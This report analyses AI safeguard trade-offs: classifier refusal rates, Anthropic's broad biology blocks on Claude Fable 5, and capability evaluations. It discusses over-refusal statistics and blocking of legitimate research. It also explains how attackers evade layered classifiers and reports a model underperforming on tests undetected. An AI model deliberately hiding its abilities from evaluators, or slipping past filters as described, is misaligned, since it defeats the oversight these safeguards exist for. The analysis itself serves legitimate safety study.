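|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe first (the final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

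Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals from the original system. That figure compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, which came from a small sample and a classifier with a different constitution. When the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design and ran it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of that traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by just under a third.

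The gain in security is also uncertain. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the 2025 design, testers would find three or four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time, even if each attempt were independent of the others. The researchers also replaced half of the forbidden questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The final system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to show by how much.

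### How the two stages work

The final system handles each exchange in four steps.

1. While Claude writes an answer, a probe scores it. The probe is a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of numbers Claude has already computed in producing the answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the score stays below a first, low cutoff, the answer goes through with no further checks. This happens for about 94.5% of traffic.
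3. If the score passes that cutoff, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from one of Anthropic's smaller models, which reads the request and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses only if the result passes a second cutoff.

Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. If the probe refused everything it flagged, the system would block about 110 times as many exchanges. Because the probe only escalates, a false positive at the first stage uses a little extra computing and perhaps causes a short delay. A false negative there is as harmful as it would be if the probe refused exchanges itself, because the exchange never reaches the second classifier.

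The two stages therefore need very different cutoffs. Suppose missing a dangerous answer is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and refusing a harmless one is 1,000 times as bad as checking it needlessly. A miss is then a million times as bad as a needless check, so the system should refuse when the probability of danger is above about 0.1%, but escalate when it is above roughly one in a million. The company can't escalate quite that often, because the second classifier costs far more to run than the probe.

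Adding a weak first classifier can reduce the number of harmless requests that the system refuses. In earlier experiments, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*) found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone. They think this is because the classifiers make different mistakes, so the first clears some harmless requests that the second would have blocked. They also warn that an attacker who fools the weak classifier never faces the strong one, so the system can't catch a larger share of harmful requests than the first classifier does.

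### What the refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic's public summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which is a different quantity:

refusal rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The published refusal rate is consistent with any false positive rate from zero to about 0.05%. The false positive rate would be zero if one request in 2,000 (0.05%) were dangerous and the classifiers refused exactly those. It would be about 0.05% if no requests were dangerous, because every refusal would then be a false positive.

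Anthropic also has not published the recall on real traffic. The 95% figure from 2025 comes from testing an older system on synthetic attacks. The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because it counts only attacks that worked on most of the forbidden questions and excludes isolated harmful answers. For the base rate, the earlier experiments rely on the assumption that harmful requests make up a "negligible fraction" of traffic.

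An outsider can only assume values and work out what they imply. The table below assumes that recall is 95% and that Anthropic rejected a lower cutoff that would have doubled refusals to 0.1% and raised recall to 97%. The limits on the implied cost ratio then follow as they did for the invented chatbot.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful requests caught, per million | Harmless requests refused, per million | Implied cost ratio |
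|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 405 | 4 to 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 490 | 52 to 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 499 | 525 to 25,000 |

The same refusal rate is compatible with treating a failure to block a weapons answer as 4 times or 25,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Most of the uncertainty in this ratio comes from the base rate. Lowering the assumed recall from 95% to 50% would only about double the ratio's lower limits.

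Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the classifiers' precision. If reviewers read a sample of refused conversations and judged a fifth of them dangerous, the classifiers would be blocking four harmless conversations for each dangerous one, and the implied ratio would be at least 4, whatever the base rate or recall. Reviewers would misjudge some users' intentions, but they would need to read only hundreds of conversations. The upper limit is harder to find because it depends on how many more attacks a lower cutoff would catch.

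OpenAI has published estimates of some of its misses. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy before any filters act. To get these figures, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations and counted the violations with automatic labels. This method would work poorly for weapons requests. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the labelling wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be about 100 wrong flags for each correct one.

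Even a well-measured ratio would average over error rates that differ widely by subject. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. This increase is about nine times the one on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. A chemist who uses Claude for work may therefore find it far more obstructive than the average suggests, while most users never notice the classifiers.

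The harm from a miss varies too, because one leaked answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with full help from the AI model and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assume that the classifiers let full help through on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The classifiers then cut the novice's chance of finishing the project from about 8% to about two in a million. The researchers stress that real projects are messier and that people can recover from mistakes. But if this calculation is roughly right, many scattered misses matter much less than one method that works every time, and the average harm per missed request is a poor measure of the danger.

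### Where the tolerable rate came from

Neither paper justifies Anthropic's limit on refusals by comparing harms, such as how much a chemist loses when Claude cuts off a conversation and how much everyone else could lose when an answer about weapons gets through. Sharma and colleagues treat false positives as a matter of practical deployment viability, along with computing overhead and response speed. They want few false positives "to avoid frustrating legitimate users". Cunningham and colleagues refer to "stringent false positive and computational constraints required for deployment", but don't specify what these constraints were or who set them.

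The standard for a viable refusal rate also changed within a year. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues called a refusal rate of about 1.74% acceptable for a version covering all four kinds of weapon, and cited a rise of only 0.38 points in refusals as evidence that the chemical version was practical. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues wrote that this same rise, along with the computing it required, had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. The obvious change between the two papers is that the researchers had learned how to reduce refusals. Neither paper suggests that an unnecessary refusal had become more harmful.

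The amount of computing required may also have affected the balance. The final system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe, or 140 more refusals per million requests. It used about an eighth as much computing. It also had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities, but only one was found in one system and five in the other, so the difference could easily be luck. The researchers measured the two refusal rates on different traffic, so the increase in refusals may not be real. If it is, users put up with more refusals mainly so that Anthropic could run the classifiers more cheaply.

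This suggests that the tolerable refusal rate came mostly from what made the product deployable. Deployability is partly a question of harm, since frustrating a user is a small harm and a filter too annoying to release protects nobody. Judgements about harm also clearly shaped other decisions, such as what to forbid and the focus on universal jailbreaks. But customers can cancel a subscription over a refusal, while people who might die in an attack have no similar way to influence the company. A limit based on deployability therefore gives the most direct influence to the people who bear the false positives.

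When it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI was more open about which type of error worried it more. It said it was starting with conservative cybersecurity safeguards, which could create friction for harmless users, and would try to reduce that friction later. The statement does not show how much more OpenAI worried about one error than the other.

Anthropic wrote the list of forbidden content, set the limits on refusals and decided that the results were good enough. Outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, attacked versions of the classifiers, but the papers don't mention anyone outside Anthropic helping to decide how many harmless conversations to block.

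### Whether the trade-off is forced

Early evidence seemed to show that every gain in safety required more refusals of harmless requests, which would make the cutoff the only choice that mattered. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless questions that look harmful and 600 that are harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful questions also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on both measures. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the harmless questions. The researchers had picked these questions because several leading models refused them, so the refusal rates are much higher than in everyday use.

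The correlation shows that most developers were at different points on similar curves, but a developer can also reach a better curve. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 moved along one curve, going from refusing 57% of the harmless questions to 13% while answering more of the harmful ones. GPT-4 was on a better curve, since it refused about as few harmless questions as the last of these versions and many more harmful ones. The trade-off also differed between models. When the researchers added an instruction to be safe as well as helpful, GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more of the harmful questions and 55% more of the harmless ones. For a model from the French company Mistral, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

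One way to improve the curve is to train the model to suit its filter. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, point out that a filter makes most of its mistakes on answers that score close to the cutoff. A model trained only to avoid being blocked may learn to write answers that fall just below it. Their method, Boundary Guidance, instead rewards answers that the filter can confidently classify as safe or unsafe. They tested it on four small models, with another AI model grading the results. Harmfulness fell in all four, while helpfulness rose significantly in two and did not change significantly in the others.

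Boundary Guidance still needs a value for the harm of blocking a safe answer relative to the harm of showing an unsafe one. Ball and Haupt include this ratio in their theory, but they had no figures for either harm, so their training reward in effect treats the two as equal. They suggest that companies with better estimates of the relative harms use their own values. When they trained with the filter's scores but no reward for helpfulness, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything.

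More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful with legitimate ones, as it is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding filters, on difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The results therefore show that training can improve safety and helpfulness at once, but they don't give the error rates that ordinary users experience.

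OpenAI can also use more than one cutoff. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says it trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. A stricter cutoff for these users makes sense even if each type of error does the same harm whoever the user is, provided harmful requests are more common in that group. But users flagged by mistake will then have more of their harmless requests refused.

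Developers with a better classifier still have to choose whether to use it to catch more attacks or to refuse fewer harmless requests. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoff so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On that test, any improvement in the classifier went into catching more attacks. Keeping the same limit as a classifier improves also changes the implied weight of a missed attack relative to a harmless refusal. Suppose that, at the limit, an old classifier stopped one more attack for every 1,000 additional harmless refusals. A better classifier would already catch most attacks at a lower refusal rate, so at the limit it might stop only one more for every 10,000. Keeping the limit at 0.1% would then mean treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as before, relative to a harmless refusal.

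## Blocking almost all biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic kept its earlier classifiers under a strict limit on refusals. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set that limit aside for biology and sent nearly every biology question to a weaker model. A false positive here is a harmless biology question that goes to the weaker model. A false negative is a question that Fable 5 answers in a way that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

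### From the launch to the August update

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to everyone. It reserved Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Anthropic explained in its launch post that it had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and the new models were better at real laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This ability could help researchers develop gene therapies, which use such shells to deliver treatments, but it could also help somebody design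 a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore had its classifiers pass most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a switch it calls a fallback. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers that the safeguards were "tuned first for robustness" and that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. The trade publication pharmaphorum, in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions at the model's launch, when Anthropic was promoting it for drug discovery.

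Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models over a cybersecurity concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 30 June it had restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. It reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 would now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, explain biology to students and give clinicians more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

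### The safety margin

Anthropic's diagram of the update arranges requests from harmless on the left to harmful on the right. Clearly benign requests are dark green, clearly harmful ones are red, and those that could serve either medicine or weapons ("dual-use") are orange. Between the dark green and the orange is a light green safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier may block anyway. In June the boundary where blocking begins was far to the left. In August Anthropic moved it to the right but kept blocking part of the safety margin.

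A safety margin is a low cutoff in the decision rule. Blocking a request with a 99.9% chance of being harmless makes sense only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a needless block. Anthropic describes the requests in the margin as "almost certainly benign" but gives no percentage, so outsiders can tell that the implied ratio is high but not how high.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a second reason for a margin, in the context of cybersecurity. People who want a harmful answer disguise the request as something innocent, which moves it to the left on the diagram. A wider margin means they need a better disguise. It can therefore be right to block a kind of question that is harmless 99.99% of the time, if attackers would otherwise learn to ask in that form. This also makes the ratio harder to infer. While the block is in place, few attackers try that kind of question,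 so anyone who estimates the danger from current traffic will overestimate how averse the company is to misses.

When a company blocks harmless requests as a precaution, outsiders may see any way around the block as a safety failure, which gives the company a reason to block even more. The June export controls exposed this drawback. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed the controls after learning of their report. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and judged that the method had bypassed only the precautionary part of its safeguards. Even so, it trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

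### Blocking, waiting or launching without the block

Anthropic gave two reasons for the broad block. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which counts against a narrower block, and waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model by "weeks or months".

| Option in June | Who answers biology questions | Who answers other questions | Risk of biological misuse of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
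| Launch with the old, narrow weapons classifier | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Highest |
| Launch with almost all biology blocked | Opus | Fable 5 | Lower |
| Wait for a better classifier | Opus | Opus | None until launch |

The risk of catastrophe is a reason not to launch with the narrow classifier, but it doesn't determine a cutoff. Suppose a needless fallback costs a user one minute, and a pandemic would kill a million people who each had 40 years left to live. The pandemic would be about 20 trillion times as bad, so Anthropic should block any question with more than one chance in 20 trillion of causing it. That rule would also block many questions outside biology. To set a usable cutoff, the company has to estimate how likely an answer is to lead to an attack, and its August announcement contains no such estimate.

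Biologists would not have had Fable 5 during a delay either, so the false positives left them no worse off than waiting would have. The benefit to everybody else of getting the model sooner offsets the added risk of misuse. Anthropic would also have lost weeks or months of sales by waiting, which the announcement doesn't mention. On this account, the release date came first, and the company blocked whatever its classifier could not sort by then.

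For most users, releasing Fable 5 early was probably better than waiting for the narrower classifier. That classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, and Fable 5 was suspended for 19 of those days, so programmers and others had about 40 days of use that they would otherwise have missed. Early release may also have helped Anthropic narrow the classifier, since the company stores Fable traffic for 30 days partly to find false positives. Waiting until August would not have helped professional biologists, because the new classifier still blocks their questions.

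But the comparison only supports launching with some broad block. To justify blocking questions about blood tests in particular, Anthropic would have to show that its classifier couldn't yet separate them from dangerous ones without missing too many attacks. That may well be true, since the company says the August version is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones.

Anthropic could also have given verified biologists access on the first day. It already had partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. It promised biologists access "in the coming weeks", and announced on 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch, that it had enrolled its first participants.

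OpenAI took more time with a later model, GPT-6 Astra, although its concern was cyberattacks rather than biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while staff strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI still expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

### What changed in August

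An 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a higher cutoff, a better classifier or a new definition of what to block, and Anthropic's account has elements of all three. Its diagram shows the boundary moving, and in the caption Anthropic credits a classifier that distinguishes better. The company also rewrote the constitution, its list of forbidden and allowed content, to spell out which harmless uses are exempt. It asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier.

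The coloured zones in the diagram haven't moved, so Anthropic isn't claiming to have changed its view of what is dangerous. It already considered questions about blood tests harmless in June. For everyday questions like these, the main change was probably that Anthropic stopped making its classifier block nearly all biology. The new classifier may also be better at separating a student's question about viruses from a weapons question, which would mean a better ROC curve, but the announcement gives no error rates to support this.

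It also gives no figure for recall. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. A fall in recall from 99% to 90% would fit that description but let through ten times as many dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next version, promises "robust protection against genuine threats" but also gives no number for biology. The company had been more specific about cybersecurity at the June launch, when it reported that outsiders had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

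Anthropic could settle the matter by running the June and August classifiers on the same set of biology questions and publishing both error rates. It would have to label the questions under a single version of the constitution. Otherwise, measured recall could stay at 95% while the new classifier let through questions that the old version counted as dangerous.

### One session in twenty, or nearly every biology question

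At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Fewer than 5% therefore had at least one, counting fallbacks triggered by biology, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of queries, not sessions, and comes from narrower weapons classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

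The change of unit alone could produce a gap that large. If 100 sessions had 100 requests each, and five of those sessions had one fallback each, then 5% of sessions would have a fallback but only 0.05% of requests would trigger one. After a fallback, Anthropic's apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and neither percentage measures how many requests this affects. If the fallbacks came halfway through on average and no users switched back, the weaker model would answer about 2.5% of all requests.

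For a biologist, the relevant rate is the share of biology questions affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from outside evaluators. The share of affected work depends heavily on how much science each test contains.

| What is counted | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All sessions, in Anthropic's early data | under 5% |
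| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions put by Vals AI | nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, also scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th.

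It is also unclear which fallbacks the 85% figure covers. In August it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September Anthropic described it as the fall in fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose research questions made up a fifth of the fallbacks in June and Anthropic went on blocking all of them. An 85% cut in fallbacks on elementary questions would then reduce the total by only 68%. Both statements can be accurate if fallbacks on research questions fell by a similar proportion. They can also both be accurate if research questions were no more than a few per cent of the total, which would mean that almost everyone the June classifier stopped was asking something ordinary.

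Anthropic also counts false positives differently from the people it blocks. In the August post, a false positive is a block on content outside the scope of the safeguards. Virology is inside that scope, so when the classifier stops a vaccine researcher, Anthropic counts the block as correct. By the definition used here, the block is a false positive because the researcher was harmless. This difference may explain why Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The low rate is compatible with blocking a large fraction of professional biologists' questions, which the same page tells them to expect.

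### What the block cost, and whom

Anthropic's own results suggest that the researchers lost a lot. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. In a later test, nearly half of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed worked in the laboratory, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and the laboratory test used an unrestricted model with specialised software. But if they are even roughly right, the public version blocks some of the model's most valuable uses.

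Clinicians and patients lost less, since Opus could usually answer a question about a blood test, and the August update restored most of what they had lost. On the day the company announced its first verified biologists, it also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but those working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

Outside evaluators couldn't measure what Fable 5 knew about biology, because the classifiers blocked their test questions and the evaluators had no public access to Mythos 5. Anthropic justifies the block by saying that Fable 5 is unusually capable in biology, but independent testers can't check this on the version they can use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private test for an unrelated reason, Anthropic's new rule that it would store all traffic for 30 days.

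Biology users knew when they had triggered a safeguard, but Anthropic initially planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from across the field, including safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic then told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", according to Simon Willison's blog, and switched to visible fallbacks. A hidden false positive harms the user more than a visible one, because a user who doesn't know the answer was deliberately made worse may rely on it and won't know to complain.

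### What a fallback does to the trade-off

When a classifier flags a harmless question, a refusal leaves the user with no answer, while a fallback gives them Opus's answer instead of Fable's. The difference between those answers is small for a question about symptoms and large for a new protein design. Suppose answering a dangerous question is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The classifier should then refuse when the probability of danger is above 1%. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, answering a dangerous question is 990 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, and the cutoff drops to about 0.1%. A company that adds a fallback can therefore block far more harmless questions even if it is no more worried about weapons than before.

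The fallback also means that a correct block prevents only the extra harm Fable could have done, because a dangerous user still gets an answer from Opus, subject to that model's own safeguards. The method works best when the weaker model is good enough for ordinary users but not for attackers, which becomes harder to achieve as weaker models improve. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable's, and that it falls back to Opus 5.

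Developers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface receive a plain refusal unless they set up the fallback, and Bricken and colleagues warn that they have to do so on every request. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Billing has also made false positives more expensive. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before the model produced any output. By September, it was charging for such requests when the biology classifier blocked them, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge discourages attackers from trying thousands of wordings, but it also applies to harmless users. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), a scientist whose 100,000-token document was blocked would pay $1, plus a separate charge for Opus's answer.

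### Different thresholds for different users

A company can be right to answer a question from one person and block the same question from another. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain virology question is dangerous, but only one in 100,000 of those in verified laboratories, and that answering a dangerous person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The company should then block any group in which more than about one in 10,000 askers is dangerous, which means blocking the public and answering the laboratories. Verified researchers also lose more from a block, which strengthens the case for answering them, but a malicious insider with a laboratory could do far more harm with the answer than a novice could.

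Anthropic applies this reasoning through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development. In June, the company planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small group of researchers, but the programme it described in September uses safeguards designed for professional research. These users therefore still face a cutoff, but a higher one. Anthropic says a parallel scheme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October. That scheme is closed to people on the free plan.

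OpenAI also tightens Astra's cutoff for accounts flagged as high-risk, and in cybersecurity it monitors more of their activity. It planned looser access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, starting with a small group of testers. An unknown user who asks Astra about cybersecurity therefore starts with a middle threshold that OpenAI can tighten or loosen, while one who asks Fable 5 about virology starts with the strict threshold and has to qualify for a looser one. OpenAI's approach spares many harmless users an application, but it depends on recognising dangerous accounts, and a careful attacker with a new account will get the ordinary threshold. Anthropic has begun to do something similar by using "account trust signals" in its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, though the help page that mentions these signals doesn't list them.

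### Who gets verified and who can appeal

Anthropic verifies life science organisations, which suits a drug company better than a student or a biologist working alone. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was working with the US government to add others at home and abroad. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life science researchers could apply through the programme. The government is a partner in it, but the September post doesn't explain how much say officials have over who gets in. A company or government that chooses the members also decides who faces the remaining false positives, and small or foreign laboratories are likely to face more of them.

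OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is similarly selective. It is for institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their governance and safety arrangements before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

A user who thinks Fable 5 has blocked a harmless question can edit the question and try again, accept an answer from Opus or click "Send feedback". Anthropic's help page invites reports from people whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked, and says the reports help the company narrow the safeguards. The page doesn't mention an appeal, a deadline for a reply or a reviewer outside the company. A report may prevent the same error for later users, but the person who sends it has no assurance that anyone will reconsider their own case.

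## Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards

Anthropic put its broad biology block on Fable 5 because it thought the model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers base such judgements on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could seriously help someone cause catastrophic harm. Their policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Here a false positive is a model that gets the stronger safeguards but couldn't give serious help, and a false negative is one that could give such help but doesn't get the safeguards.

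A developer decides whether stronger safeguards are needed for only a handful of models a year, and it may never learn whether it was right. This makes its error rates harder to estimate than those of a filter, which sorts millions of requests.

### From a threat model to a verdict

Developers start with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm with the model's help. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. It concentrated on pandemics and compared the model's help with what people could do using 2023 tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for biology, called High, but uses 2021 tools as its baseline.

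Developers can't ask a novice to build a pathogen as a test, so they use proxy tasks. One of OpenAI's tests has 322 questions about virology experiments, many of them about what went wrong. Each test needs a cutoff. On this one, 36 virologists averaged 22%, and OpenAI set the cutoff at 31%, a score that only about a fifth of them beat. A group of senior staff at OpenAI then reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies, before making a recommendation.

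The connection between the cutoff and the harm is the weakest part of this approach. OpenAI doesn't explain why it compares models with the 80th percentile of experts rather than the average, and neither figure measures how much a novice would gain. A novice might gain a lot from a model that only matches an average virologist, if it's the best adviser they can find, and nothing from one that beats nearly all virologists, if they can't keep cells alive in a dish. The cutoffs also depend on few people. OpenAI recruited 12 scientists for another test, so the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score.

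### Why a failed test is more informative than a passed one

Most of these tests cover skills that a model would need to help, but that aren't sufficient. A model that can't find the mistake in a failed experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through months of such work, but one that can find it may still go wrong at another step. Anthropic calls tests "rule-out evaluations" if they can clear a model and "rule-in evaluations" if they can show that it is dangerous. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they usually need human participants.

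Suppose a fifth of new models are dangerous, and a test detects the relevant skill in 98% of the dangerous models and in half of the harmless ones. If the test doesn't detect the skill in a model, the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the test does detect it, the chance is about 33%, so the model is still more likely to be harmless.

The failure is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best, a task researchers call elicitation. If clumsy prompting meant that only 70% of dangerous models passed, a model that failed would have a 13% chance of being dangerous instead of 1%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force for Opus 4, therefore told testers to use versions of a model without safety training and to allow for the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker might add. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's change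 log that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small.

A model could also fail a test on purpose. In experiments where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests without getting caught, it succeeded. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it would choose to without encouragement.

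Tests used to rule out dangerous capabilities become less useful as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four main biology tests because recent models may be near the top of the scale. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out automated AI research by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, the test can no longer rule out that capability. In February 2026 Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher, but acknowledged that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

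### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

For Opus 4, Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that only Anthropic, of the seven AI companies compared, had such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

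The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. A group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.7 times. Anthropic had derived two cutoffs from a simple model of how uplift changes the risk of catastrophe. It considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable, and thought 5 times or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower cutoff, and a company that applied the cutoff mechanically would have counted the trial in the model's favour. But each average was uncertain by about 13 percentage points. If the control group had scored 22%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 2.9 times. The other evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reported that experts who probed the model found it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but also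 made "critical errors" that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the danger, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3, its third level of protection, which added narrow classifiers against weapons questions and stronger defences against theft of the model. It decided that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3, although the participants had used an earlier version of that model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision.

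Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This is a rule-out standard, which puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. If the policy had required proof of danger instead, the Opus 4 results would not have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The table shows how much the choice of standard changes the implied cost ratio.

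| Standard | Add safeguards when the probability of danger is above | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must be 95% sure that the model is dangerous | 95% | 1/19 |
| Danger must be more likely than not | 50% | 1 |
| Somebody must be 95% sure that the model is safe | 5% | 19 |
| Somebody must be 99% sure that the model is safe | 1% | 99 |

Moving the burden of proof while requiring the same 95% confidence multiplies the weight of a missed danger by 361. Anthropic never stated how confident it had to be, so outsiders can tell that it worried more about misses, but not how much more. But the standard let Anthropic act on weak evidence without calling it strong, as Uygun Tunç and Tunç recommend.

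A high ratio of false positives to false negatives was easier to accept because each false positive imposed a fairly small burden. The classifiers covered few topics. Security was a larger burden, and Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on it or on related tasks. Anthropic foresaw and accepted false positives, warning in a footnote that it might apply the stronger safeguards for a substantial period to models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

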